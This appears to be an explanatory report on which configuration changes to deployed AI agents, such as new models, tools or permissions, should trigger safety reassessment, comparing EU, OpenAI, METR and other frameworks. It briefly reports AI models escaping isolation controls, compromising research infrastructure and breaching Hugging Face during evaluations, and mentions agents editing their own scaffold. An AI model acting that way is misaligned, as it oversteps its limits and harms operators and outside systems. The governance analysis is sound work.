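# Configuration changes to deployed AI agents as triggers for reassessment

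## What an agent's configuration is and what counts as a change to it

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop and connects to tools, so that it can take actions as well as write text. Before deploying an agent, a careful operator (the organisation that runs it) tests it, checks what it can access, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The agent then stays in service for months and changes during that time. For example, the model's developer releases a newer version, a department asks for another tool, or an administrator widens an access right. Such a change can take minutes and involves no learning, but the resulting agent may behave quite differently from the one the operator tested. The question is which of these changes should require a new safety assessment, and on what evidence.

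### One agent, taken apart

A hypothetical wholesaler uses an agent to process supplier invoices. When an invoice arrives by e-mail, a program passes the message to a language model, together with instructions and a list of functions the model may request. The model replies with a request to extract the text from the attached PDF. The program extracts the text, adds it to the model's input and calls the model again. The model then requests the matching purchase order, compares the amounts, requests a ledger entry and drafts a payment, which is held until a clerk approves it. The model only produces text, and the program around it turns some of that text into actions. This is why Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, hold that a model becomes an agent only inside such software.

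The invoice agent has five parts that its operator can change.

| Part | Meaning | In the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | The trained model the agent calls, down to its exact version | One dated release of a commercial model |
| Scaffold | The code, prompts and settings around the model that run its loop, manage its context (the text the model receives at each call) and pass on its tool calls | The program that runs the loop, with its standing instruction to check every invoice against a purchase order |
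| Tools | Functions the agent can call | Text extraction, ledger lookup, ledger entry, payment drafting |
| Permissions | What the agent may do with a tool, on which resources, and whether a person must approve first | Ledger entries go through automatically; a clerk approves every payment |
| Data sources | Stores or feeds the agent can read | The invoice mailbox, the purchase-order archive, the supplier register |

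Many sources use "harness" for what the table calls "scaffold", and some use it more broadly. Gertler and colleagues use it for everything around the model, including tools and permissions. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) uses "scaffolding" for what builds the agent before the first prompt and "harness" for what runs it afterwards. This distinction is hard to maintain in practice because the software keeps reassembling the prompt and the tool list while the agent works.

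### The configuration as a tuple

The configuration is the full set of these five parts in force at one time. As a tuple, which is simply an ordered list, the configuration at time $t$ is

$$C_t = (M_t, S_t, T_t, P_t, D_t),$$

where $M$ is the base model, $S$ the scaffold, $T$ the tools, $P$ the permissions and $D$ the data sources. A configuration change is a discrete, datable alteration of any part: a moment at which the list just before differs from the list just after. If the wholesaler moves its agent to a new model release at nine on Monday morning, the change is

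$$(M, S, T, P, D) \to (M', S, T, P, D).$$

Researchers divide an agent's configuration in different ways. In *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) represent an agent as a pair of model parameters and scaffold, then divide the scaffold into prompts, memory, tools and control logic. *HarnessX* (2026), which describes a toolkit for assembling agents, also separates the model from the rest so that a developer can replace either one without changing the other. *AgentBetta* (2026) uses an eight-element tuple that separates tools from permissions and has a version so that researchers can reconstruct every run.

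How finely a configuration is divided into parts affects which changes stand out in the record. If permissions are recorded as part of the scaffold, switching off the clerk's approval looks like any other edit to a settings file. Permissions also change independently of the other parts. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes settings layered by user, project and organisation, so the same agent can work under different rules with no change to the model.

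The five-part list omits a distinction that Gertler and colleagues draw between permission rules and the sandbox, which is the technical boundary around the files, networks and processes an agent can reach. They separate the two because each can fail independently. An agent inside an intact sandbox can still delete something it had no authority to delete, and approval rules cannot contain a process that has escaped its sandbox. $P$ includes both here, so a record of a change to $P$ has to state which of them changed.

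One change by the operator can alter several items in the list. In the coding agent that *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* describes, the software rebuilds the prompt and the tool descriptions whenever the set of tools changes, so adding a tool also changes the text the model receives. $M$ may stand for several models. For example, a *HarnessX* configuration assigns models to roles such as main worker and judge, with a fallback policy for each role, and an agent that switches to its declared fallback is still in the same configuration. $D$ lists the stores but not their contents, so connecting a personnel archive changes the configuration, but new invoices arriving in a connected store do not, even though they may well contain something dangerous.

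### Events and drift

The invoice agent can also change without anyone editing it. Suppose it keeps notes on suppliers, such as which ones round up and which ones send duplicates in December. After six months it has thousands of notes and handles invoices differently than it did in its first week, but nobody can say which day it became a different agent. Continued training, in which a developer keeps adjusting the model's parameters on new data, also changes an agent through small steps that add up.

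Ren and colleagues further distinguish the temporary state of a run from lasting updates to the agent. The agent typically discards temporary state, such as a half-finished plan for the current invoice, when the task ends. They count only lasting updates as changes to the agent, whether to its parameters (slow, costly and global) or to its scaffold (faster and easier to reverse). They treat memory as part of the scaffold. To date changes, it helps to separate the rule by which the agent stores and retrieves notes, which is a setting in $S$, from the notes themselves, which accumulate without a change to that setting. Switching memory on is then an event, and the accumulation of notes that follows is drift.

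Whether a change is gradual or a single event depends partly on how people release it. When a developer trains a model for three months and then ships the result as a new version, the gradual process becomes a single event, $M \to M'$. Similarly, when an administrator copies another agent's notes into the invoice agent's memory in one afternoon, the invoice agent gains in a single event experience that the other agent built up gradually.

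The difference matters because the operator can assess an event before it takes effect. The operator can hold back the proposed change, build the new configuration on a test system, run the tests and reject the change. Drift comes with no proposal, so the operator can only measure the agent after it has changed and compare the result with an earlier measurement. By then the agent has already been working in its new state. This approach is also laborious. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) discusses safety cases, which are structured arguments, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. To keep a safety case valid for a continuously evolving system, its owner has to continuously take in, verify and version new evidence. The paper lists too much evidence and a lack of shared standards and automation among the obstacles.

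An event trigger is a rule that requires reassessment when a named event occurs, regardless of the review schedule or monitoring data. It supplements periodic review. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a report from the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, recommends that operators revisit their restrictions on an AI system both at set intervals and whenever its risk profile changes.

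### What a change can alter

The tuple lists what an operator can edit. Edits can have different kinds of effects, and the distinction matters because different tests detect different kinds.

Capability is what the agent can accomplish when it tries, measured on tasks. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a similar philosophical account, which holds that a system can do something exactly when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". A low score may only mean that the testers failed to show what the model can do, so they put work into elicitation, the effort to bring out the most a model can do in a test, for instance through better prompts, more computing time or additional tools. An affordance is an access or resource that lets a capability have effects, such as a network connection or a credential. Propensity is what the agent tends to do under ordinary working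 conditions, regardless of what it could do at its best.

The invoice agent shows how one of the first two can change without the other. Until Friday, its payment tool used a bank credential that allowed only drafts, so a clerk had to release each payment. On Monday, the treasurer replaces it with a credential that also allows the agent to release payments of up to 10,000 euros. The model, the scaffold, the tool's code and the data sources stay the same, so only $P$ changes in the tuple. The agent's capability is also unchanged, because in a trial against a simulated bank, where the tester supplies whatever access the task needs, it would fill in and release payments as well on Monday as on Friday. But if an invoice has a forged account number, the agent can now send money to that account, whereas on Friday it could only create a draft for the clerk to catch.

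Stix and colleagues distinguish a system's abilities from its access. A system with the ability to correspond by e-mail cannot use it until somebody connects the system to a mail server, and a system with access to cloud accounts and credential management can allocate resources to itself or raise its own privileges. They also distinguish access from authorisation. A system may be able to read a social media site without having permission to post, or have permission to post but no access to the site.

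This result depends on how the tester sets up the trial. If the tester had withheld the credential on Friday, the agent would have failed to release a payment, and the failure would have looked like a lack of capability. Stix and colleagues avoid this problem by defining capability for a system that is well elicited and sufficiently resourced. New tools are harder to classify than new credentials because they can change capability and affordances at the same time. A code interpreter, for example, may let the invoice agent reconcile accounts it previously got wrong and also run programs on the company's network.

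The terminology is not settled either. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), which proposes a governance framework for agents, classifies an agent's components and design as affordances, and executing code or altering permissions as capabilities. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code that developers of the most advanced models can use to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. It lists capabilities, propensities and affordances separately as sources of risk, and groups access to tools with factors such as the level of human oversight and the number of users.

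A model's propensities can change a great deal with the software around it. In July 2026, during internal cybersecurity evaluations, OpenAI's models bypassed isolation controls and compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure and of outside systems. OpenAI then built a new evaluation of how prone its models are to attack infrastructure outside a task's bounds. Gertler and colleagues report that OpenAI found this propensity can fall more than 100-fold under a production scaffold and system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before any user input), compared with the research set-up. The experiments are preliminary, and the figure comes from OpenAI itself and applies to one evaluation. Even so, an operator who plans to strip down a production prompt has some reason to check behaviour as well as test scores.

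### What a safety assessment is a claim about

A safety test result applies to the configuration tested, not to the model alone. On a benchmark of 50 mobile-app programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 2% with one scaffold and 12% with another. Gertler and colleagues, who report the comparison, caution that it did not equalise computing effort, but they conclude that both performance and safety results apply to the combination of a model and its surrounding software.

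Assessing each part of a configuration separately and adding up the results may not show how the whole agent will perform. In an IBM study, *Continuous Process-Level Evaluation for Evolving Enterprise AI Agent Skills*, Vo, Doshi and Sheinin (2026) ran an agent, similar to the invoice agent, that allocates revenue and costs across a company's applications. They varied the task, the written instructions, the scaffold and the model across 240 runs. In four of six comparisons, the effect of the choice of instructions depended on the scaffold. The result is exploratory, because each combination had only ten runs and the analysis did not correct for multiple comparisons, but it tentatively supports testing the combination that will run.

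A passed test may cover little of what an agent does. In 175 of the same runs the final figures were right, but in 162 of those the agent had still deviated elsewhere, for example by skipping a required phase or calling a tool with the wrong scope. Vo and colleagues do not rank the deviations by seriousness, and many may be harmless. But an assessor who checked only the totals would have no evidence about whether the invoice agent had looked for duplicates before paying.

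An assessment therefore needs a stated scope. In *Agent Calibration under Deployment Change*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose a "scope fingerprint" that records, among other things, the model and provider identifiers, scaffold and tool versions, data snapshots and resource limits under which an agent qualified. The scope can cover a range of configurations. For example, the wholesaler's assessors might approve either of two model versions with payments of up to 1,000 euros, if they tested both at that limit. In the European Commission chapter, a "model" can also cover many versions, including versions with access to different tools, and the chapter calls for evaluations with scaffolds and tools equivalent to those developers expect in use.

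A change that takes the agent outside the stated scope voids the assessment only in the sense that the earlier tests no longer give grounds for thinking the agent is safe, though it may be. Liu and colleagues distinguish four test results (pass, fail, unknown and not run) and do not count missing evidence as a pass. Under that scheme, the new credential turns the old pass into an unknown. Smooth running after the change is not enough to restore the pass, because an agent can stay operational while losing abilities its job requires.

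Taken literally, this would require a new assessment after every corrected typo in a prompt. Gertler and colleagues call a change material when it alters any component of the surrounding software, the model paired with it, or the ability to retain and reverse changes. This broad definition suits their purpose, which is to keep a record. Reassessment takes far more work than a log entry, so it needs a narrower test, under which a change is material if it undermines the reasons for accepting the risk. If the wholesaler accepted the risk because a clerk saw every payment, the new credential is material even though no capability score has changed.

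Two borderline cases don't fit neatly with the idea that an operator makes each change on a known date. An agent may edit its own scaffold, making a change that perhaps no person proposed. A tool hosted by another company may also change while keeping the same name, which changes the agent without changing the operator's configuration list.

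## Existing rules that require reassessment after a change

Several laws, codes and company policies already require a repeat safety assessment after a change. Nearly all of them concern catastrophic risks from the most advanced models, so they apply to the few companies that train those models and not to most organisations that run agents. The EU's AI Act distinguishes providers, which develop a model or an AI system and put it on the market or into use under their own name, from deployers, which use an AI system in their own work. The company that trained the invoice agent's base model is that model's provider. The wholesaler is a deployer, and also the agent's provider if it built the agent itself.

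### The EU Code of Practice

The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" (in practice, the most capable models) to assess and reduce the large-scale harms they could cause. The European Commission's chapter on safety and security offers one way to meet these duties. The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) says the Commission can enforce them from 2 August 2026, for example by demanding information or access to a model, or by recalling it.

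The chapter has a light and a full assessment. Measure 1.2 requires light tests, which may be automated, at trigger points throughout a model's life. A provider picks these points itself and justifies them in its safety framework, the document that describes how it manages risk. The chapter's examples include elapsed time, training compute, user access, inference compute (computing power used while the model answers) and affordances. A provider could therefore make every new tool a trigger for testing. It could also argue for using training compute alone, in which case adding a tool would never trigger a light test.

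A full assessment has four steps: identify the systemic risks, analyse each one, decide whether they are acceptable, and if they aren't, add safeguards and start again. The provider may reuse any part of an earlier assessment that still fits. It must complete this process before a model first reaches the market, and again whenever it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification for accepting the risk has been "materially undermined". Measure 7.6 gives examples of such grounds. One is a material change in the model's capabilities, propensities or affordances, whether through further post-training (training after the main run), access to additional tools or more inference compute. Others are material changes in how people use the model or build it into AI systems, serious incidents and near misses, and developments that cast doubt on the earlier tests.

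The results go into an updated Model Report, the provider's account of the model's risks for the EU's AI Office. A provider has a "reasonable amount of time" to complete an update after discovering grounds for it, but if it deliberately changes a model, it must finish the assessment and the report before the change reaches the market. The provider must give the AI Office access to the updated report within five business days of confirming the update. It may take up to 15 business days longer if the office considers it to be acting in good faith and already has an interim report. For its most capable models, a provider must also give the office an updated report every six months. It can skip this update if the model has not changed, if a more capable one will replace it within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with one already assessed.

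A provider that adds a payment tool to its own assistant probably has to finish an assessment first, even if it leaves the model's parameters alone. Measure 7.6 names additional tools, and the chapter's "model" includes versions with different tools, so the argument that the provider changed a product and not "a model" is weak. A wider permission is harder to classify because none of the examples mentions one. The provider would have to treat it as a change in affordances, which in the chapter include the level of human oversight.

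### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers capabilities that could lead to the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Section 3.2 applies to any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a capability threshold if no existing safeguards report addresses the risks. Its examples include every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, any agent that substantially advances the capability frontier (even if only OpenAI's staff use it), and smaller updates with unexpectedly large capability gains. They also include a significant change in a model's deployment conditions, such as "significant new features", if the earlier reports no longer reasonably apply as a result.

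This last condition is close to the narrow test of a material change. In a safeguards report, OpenAI allows the argument that a model can't cause harm because its permissions are too restricted. If a release depends on that argument, the argument no longer holds once the model has wider permissions.

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a covered model goes through automated tests before deployment. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders, reviews the results and can request deeper study by experts. It judges whether the safeguards are sufficient and makes a recommendation to the company's leadership. A model at the "High" threshold needs sufficient safeguards before release. The framework sets no deadline in days, and the group decides whether it applies in unclear cases.

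A footnote narrows the scope for models that OpenAI derives from another model by distilling it (training a smaller one to imitate it), fine-tuning it, or quantizing it (storing its parameters less precisely). If the original did not cross the High threshold, the derived model ordinarily needs no additional safety measures unless there is reason to believe its capability has risen significantly. This presumption is sensible for compressed copies, which will seldom outdo the original, but weaker for fine-tuned models, because fine-tuning often aims to make a model better at something. It does not cover derivatives of Astra, because OpenAI's *Path to Astra* places Astra at "Critical", the level above High. OpenAI describes the capability in question as what Astra can do "with the right tools and access", so the classification already assumes a configuration that provides them.

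OpenAI is rewriting its Preparedness Framework. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported the plan in August 2026, after an unreleased OpenAI model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 1 September, OpenAI still classified Astra under the existing framework and linked to the company's announcement of the April 2025 update, so section 3.2 appears to have still applied at that point. But OpenAI had already changed its practice. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that the company now requires enhanced monitoring for advanced models that can use external tools, which makes tool access itself a reason for a stronger safeguard. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the overhead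 of the new monitoring at about 20% of compute.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, has a different purpose. It explains how OpenAI meets its legal duties and serves as the public summary of the safety framework that the EU Code requires. OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework is still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Section 4 of the newer framework follows the Code's rules on Model Reports, with several differences.

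| Point | European Commission | OpenAI, section 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Examples of changes to the model | Further post-training, additional tools, more inference compute | Further post-training |
| Changed integrations | Material changes in use or in integration into AI systems | Use, or integration into OpenAI's systems, that materially increases risk |
| Every six months | Give the AI Office an updated report | Determine whether to update the report |
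| Exemption for an unchanged model | Capabilities, propensities and affordances "have not changed" | Capabilities "have not materially changed" |
| Lighter tests | Required at trigger points | OpenAI "may from time to time" run them |

The missing tools in the first row matter less than the exemption, because both lists are only examples. If a new tool undermined the basis on which OpenAI accepted a risk, its general rule would still require an update. The exemption departs further from the Code. If a model's test scores stay the same for six months while OpenAI connects it to mailboxes and a payment service, its affordances have changed and the Code requires a new report. Under OpenAI's wording, the model's capabilities have not materially changed, so the six-month review requires nothing. The full framework may follow the Code more closely than the public summary does, and OpenAI has made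 its Irish subsidiary responsible for complying with the Code itself.

OpenAI's rule for lighter tests also has a gap. It gives two possible triggers, the release of an updated model and a reason to believe that the model's risk profile has materially changed. But a light test is one of the main ways to find such a reason, so a company that waits for a reason before testing could miss the effect of a new tool.

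### Milestones in other policies

Most developers' policies tie assessments to stages in a model's life and to intervals. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists the timing and frequency of evaluations among the elements the policies share. Its examples are tests during training, before deployment and after deployment. A tool added to an agent between two of these tests may not be assessed until the next one.

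METR has also written a sample framework that developers can adapt, and its treatment of tools has changed between versions. An early version, METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, follows the third draft of the EU Code. It lists possible milestones for assessment during development and requires the developer to select one or two. The list includes assessment before the model gets network access or tools, but METR instead recommends assessment at each doubling of effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) and before the model starts to run significant internal operations. The draft also calls for partial or complete reassessment after material changes in how AI systems integrate the model, and after changes to system architecture that could affect its behaviour.

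METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (November 2025) no longer presents testing before adding tools as one option among several. Its standing list of trigger points during development includes lighter tests "before granting the model new tools and other abilities". It also requires a full assessment whenever there are, or will be, material changes to the model's capabilities, propensities, configurations or affordances. A tool that the developer adds after release therefore triggers reassessment only under this broader rule, and only if the change is "material". The framework is a sample that binds no company until the company adopts it, and METR doesn't believe that it reduces risks to acceptable levels.

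From October 2024 until February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required a comprehensive assessment of any model "notably more capable" than the last one assessed. A model met that description if its gains on risk-relevant tests matched a fourfold rise in effective compute, or if six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had accumulated. The six-month rule was a crude measure that Anthropic used for lack of a better one, but it did account for improvements in scaffolding. Version 3.0, in effect since 24 February 2026, comprehensively rewrote the policy around Frontier Safety Roadmaps and Risk Reports. A periodic report can cover new tools and permissions, but only in its next edition unless a separate rule requires an earlier one.

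The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework requires a risk assessment for the first external deployment of a new frontier model. Later versions need another assessment if they have meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance. The wholesaler's new bank credential would meet neither condition, even if Google ran the agent, because it changed only the agent's access.

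### California's SB 53 and the AI Act's high-risk rules

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. They must publish a transparency report before or when they release a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. In that report, developers with annual revenue above 500 million dollars must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and describe the role of outside evaluators. The law mainly requires publication and doesn't specify which tests a developer must repeat.

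The statute also lets each large developer decide when a model has changed enough to require a new report, but the developer must describe in its framework how it decides. OpenAI's governance framework, which serves as that document in California, doesn't define a substantially modified model. Because the law refers to a version of a model, adding a tool or credential without changing the model's parameters probably doesn't require a new report.

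The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply to many companies besides the frontier ones. They cover AI systems in listed uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Invoice processing isn't a listed use, but an agent that ranks job applicants would normally be covered. Before putting such a system into service, its provider has to carry out a conformity assessment, which is a check against the Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, logging, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity.

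Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Changes to a system that continues to learn don't count if the provider settled them in advance. The definition isn't limited to particular components, so it can cover a new base model, a rewritten scaffold or a wider permission. If an employer lets its hiring agent act without a recruiter's approval, which was previously required, the change affects human oversight and is probably substantial, even though the model is the same. The Act's recitals give a change of software architecture as another example. Article 43(4) sets no deadline, but the recitals treat the modified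 system as a new one, which implies an assessment before use.

Under Article 25, a deployer becomes a provider, with a provider's duties, if it substantially modifies a high-risk system or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. The wholesaler would become a provider if it connected an invoice agent it had bought to the personnel archive and used it to evaluate staff. For most listed uses, the provider does the conformity assessment itself, without an outside body, so the wholesaler would be assessing its own change with whatever expertise it has.

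These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026). A system already on the market before its date generally has to meet the requirements only if its design later changes significantly. This could give some operators a reason to delay a redesign, even one that would make the agent safer.

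### Who decides what is material

In all these texts, the company that makes a change is also the first to decide whether it matters. Under the Code, the provider judges whether it has reasonable grounds for an update. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group settles unclear cases, and in California the developer describes for itself what counts as a substantial modification. Finding that a change is material can delay a product, so the company has an incentive to find that it isn't. If two providers added the same browser tool to similar models, one could run a full assessment while the other recorded a routine update, and the wording of the texts would not show which was wrong.

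The few numerical triggers don't cover changes to tools or permissions. Anthropic's former fourfold rule and METR's doubling rule are both based on effective compute, which doesn't increase when an agent is given a bank credential. No text requires reassessment whenever an agent gains a particular class of permission, such as the power to move money.

There is still a case for discretion over which changes trigger reassessment. A fixed list would go out of date as products changed, and it would make assessors spend time on harmless edits instead of the changes that need it. The European Commission chapter states the more general principle that scrutiny should be proportionate to risk.

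The chapter also limits the provider's discretion. Measure 7.2 requires the provider to state, in the Model Report, the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which its justification for accepting the risk would no longer hold. If one of those conditions occurs, it is a ground for an update. For example, a report might state that the justification assumes human approval of every payment. The provider has to write this down before it knows which later product decision it will want to defend, and the AI Office has a copy. This is the closest any of these texts comes to an event trigger for permissions. It works only if the conditions are specific, because a condition such as "a significant increase in risk" would again leave the provider to judge whether an update is needed.

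A provider might add ten tools in ten separate releases and reasonably call each addition immaterial, even though the final agent is very different from the one it assessed. The Code's six-month rule provides some protection against this because it exempts a model only if its capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed, without the qualifier "materially". OpenAI's version adds that qualifier and omits affordances, so it provides much less protection.

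### Providers assess and deployers change

The Code's chapter applies to providers of models with systemic risk and, according to its recitals, "not AI systems". Its chairs assumed during drafting that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. But deployers make most changes to working agents, and the model's provider may never learn of them. When the provider releases a new model, it assesses that model's risks in general, but the Code doesn't require anyone to test the wholesaler's invoice agent with it.

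High harm thresholds leave another gap. OpenAI's governance framework covers risks such as a single incident with more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars in losses, and SB 53 uses similar figures. A payment of 10,000 euros to a forged account would fall far below these thresholds even if the model's provider had made the configuration change itself.

Deployers do have some duties under other rules. Once the high-risk provisions apply, deployers of high-risk systems will have to follow the provider's instructions, assign human oversight and monitor the system's operation. Public bodies and some private deployers will also have to assess the effects on fundamental rights before first use, and update that assessment when elements such as the oversight arrangements change. EU data protection law already requires an organisation that had to make a data protection impact assessment to review it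 when the risk of the processing changes. Connecting the personnel archive might well trigger such a review. The new bank credential probably would not, because its main risk is the loss of the wholesaler's own money.

Even so, there are good reasons to put the heaviest duties on model providers. A wholesaler can't test whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, because the test needs specialists, a great deal of computing and often a version of the model with its refusals removed. A provider can do this work once for thousands of deployers. If the result is bad, it can restrict or withdraw the model for all of them, while the wholesaler could only stop its own use.

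Provider tests can also cover many later changes by deployers. OpenAI aims to evaluate a model at its highest-capability settings and with the best scaffolds available, so a customer who later writes an ordinary scaffold is unlikely to get more capability from the model than the test did. The Code requires providers to consider the software into which they can reasonably foresee others integrating a model, and to include a safety margin for improvements after the assessment. For catastrophic misuse, this may protect people better than asking every deployer to run its own weak test.

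The argument has two limits. First, OpenAI itself treats a capability test as a lower bound, because scaffolds and elicitation methods keep improving after the test. Second, a provider can foresee that customers will connect payment tools, but not that this wholesaler's credential will let the agent release 10,000 euros without a clerk's approval. Only the deployer knows its credentials, its approval steps and the contents of its archives. It can run a small test of these details, which the provider can't do for it.

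This division of work requires the deployer to know which configurations the provider has assessed. The European Commission chapter gives the AI Office access to the Model Report, which describes affordances and the conditions under which the safety argument would fail. The public gets only a summary, and only "as necessary". The wholesaler may therefore have no way to find out whether its model, with the new payment tool, is still within the range the provider tested.

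## Replacing the base model

Model providers force some of the largest changes to working agents when they retire models. Requests to a retired model fail, so anyone whose agent still uses it has to choose another. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before retiring a model. OpenAI promises six months' notice for generally available models but as little as two weeks for previews, and it plans to shut down GPT-4, o1 and several other models on 23 October 2026.

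In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) matched 5,139 code changes in open-source GitHub projects to official model retirements. Kim estimates that 82% of migrations away from models that have since been shut down came after the shutdown date. About 93% of the changes simply replaced the old model's name with a new one, 8% edited prompts, and 4.5% mentioned an evaluation or a test suite in their descriptions. Many of these projects are small, and some developers may have run tests without mentioning them. Still, developers usually seem to make the replacement $M \to M'$ and leave everything else alone, often without a test that would show what else had changed.

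Replacing the base model leaves the invoice agent's prompts, tools and permissions the same but changes its skills, defaults and refusals. *AI Assurance* (2026), a guide to testing company AI systems, describes a prompt as a behavioural specification that another model may interpret differently. Suppose the wholesaler's prompt says "flag unusual invoices". The old model might flag one invoice in fifty and the new one might flag one in five, and both would be reasonable readings. But a clerk who gets ten times as many flags will probably check each one less carefully.

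### Four kinds of replacement

A new model generation is the easiest replacement to notice because it has its own name and release date. Most projects in Kim's sample stayed with the same provider and typically moved to the successor that provider recommended.

A provider can also release a new checkpoint (a later saved state of the model's parameters) under the same name, so an operator can't tell from the name alone which checkpoint a test used. For example, people disagreed about whether Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was better at cyberattacks than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The research organisation Epoch AI traces part of the disagreement to two versions of Mythos Preview, an "early" checkpoint and a much stronger one from April. Some published tests had used the early one. Many providers offer dated model versions to prevent this confusion, but an operator can use a dated version only until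 the provider retires it.

Cost is a common reason for moving to a smaller model, which may be a distilled copy of a larger one. Some developers in Kim's sample replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Haiku 4.5, a smaller model from a later generation. A newer small model can be better than an older large one at some tasks and worse at others, so the operator can't tell from the price or release date which abilities the agent has lost.

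With automatic routing, software chooses a model for each request, often sending easy requests to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive model. $M$ is then a set of models plus a rule for choosing among them, and changing the rule changes the configuration even if the set stays the same. A safety problem may not show up in average quality. For example, a well-forged invoice looks routine, so the router may send it to the weaker model, which is less likely to detect the forgery. Liu and colleagues therefore include routing settings in their record of what an assessment covers.

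### How much a replacement can add

METR publishes one of the longest series of comparable measurements. It gives agents tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the "50% time horizon", which is the length of task an agent is likely to complete half the time. Length here means how long a skilled person would need. METR's model gives the probability of success on a task of length $t$ as

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}},$$

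where $h$ is the 50% horizon and $\beta$ determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The first two columns of figures below come from the estimates that METR (2026) published in January for three Anthropic models released during 2025. The last column applies the formula to a two-hour task with $\beta = 1$ for all three, which is a simplification because METR fits $\beta$ separately for each model.

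| Model | 50% horizon (minutes) | Interval (minutes) | Success on a two-hour task if $\beta = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 | 32–106 | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 101 | 58–170 | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 | 170–729 | 73% |

The horizon grew more than fivefold within a year. The success rate on any one task can't grow like that, but as the last column shows, an agent that usually failed at a two-hour task could usually complete it two models later.

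The step from 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4 is uncertain because their intervals overlap widely. The intervals for Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 meet only at 170 minutes. Comparisons between models are a little more precise than the separate intervals suggest, because models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks. Even so, METR (2026) sees little point in asking whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

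In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its statistical model, and the correction lowered its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20%. If the estimate for Opus 4.5 fell by the full 20%, it would be 256 minutes, still about two and a half times the January figure for Opus 4. The correction doesn't change the conclusion that replacing the model can greatly extend what an agent can do.

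An operator who changes only the model's name may see a smaller gain than METR's measurements suggest, because METR fits the surrounding software to each new model. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, staff first try the model on a small set of tasks, choose a suitable scaffold and fix spurious failures. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, which limits their use for the most capable models. The measurements are also weak evidence of how well a model handles invoices. When METR applied the method to visual computer use, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software.

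A new checkpoint of the same model can matter too. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step company network attack, which would take a person about 20 hours to complete. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the earlier checkpoint finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the newer one finished in 6 of 10.

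Ten attempts with each checkpoint are too few to establish that the success rate doubled. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65% for 3 successes in 10, and from about 26% to 88% for 6 in 10. By Fisher's exact test, if both checkpoints were equally good and succeeded nine times in total across the 20 attempts, a gap of three or more successes in either direction would appear by chance about 37% of the time.

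The newer checkpoint also finished "Cooling Tower", a second simulated attack that the earlier one had never completed, in 3 of 10 attempts, which is further evidence that it is stronger. AISI concludes that later iterations of the same model can meaningfully change its capability estimates. That seems right, though the size of this change remains uncertain. An operator who reassesses an agent only when the model has a new name would miss this change.

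### Gained and lost cases

Average scores also hide which tasks improved. A gained case is one that the old model got wrong and the new model gets right, and a lost case is the reverse. With $G$ gained and $L$ lost cases among $n$, the average changes by

$$\frac{G - L}{n}.$$

The average depends only on the difference between gains ($G$) and losses ($L$), so in 200 cases a five-point rise could mean ten gains and no losses, or fifty gains and forty losses.

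Suppose the wholesaler tests both models on the same 200 invoices:

| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 162 | 8 lost |
| Old model wrong | 18 gained | 12 |

Accuracy rises from 85% to 90%, but the new model could still cost the wholesaler money. The agent can release payments itself, so if five of the eight cases it newly gets wrong are duplicate invoices for 4,000 euros each, the wholesaler could lose 20,000 euros. If each of the 18 cases it newly gets right saves a clerk ten minutes, the benefit is three hours of work.

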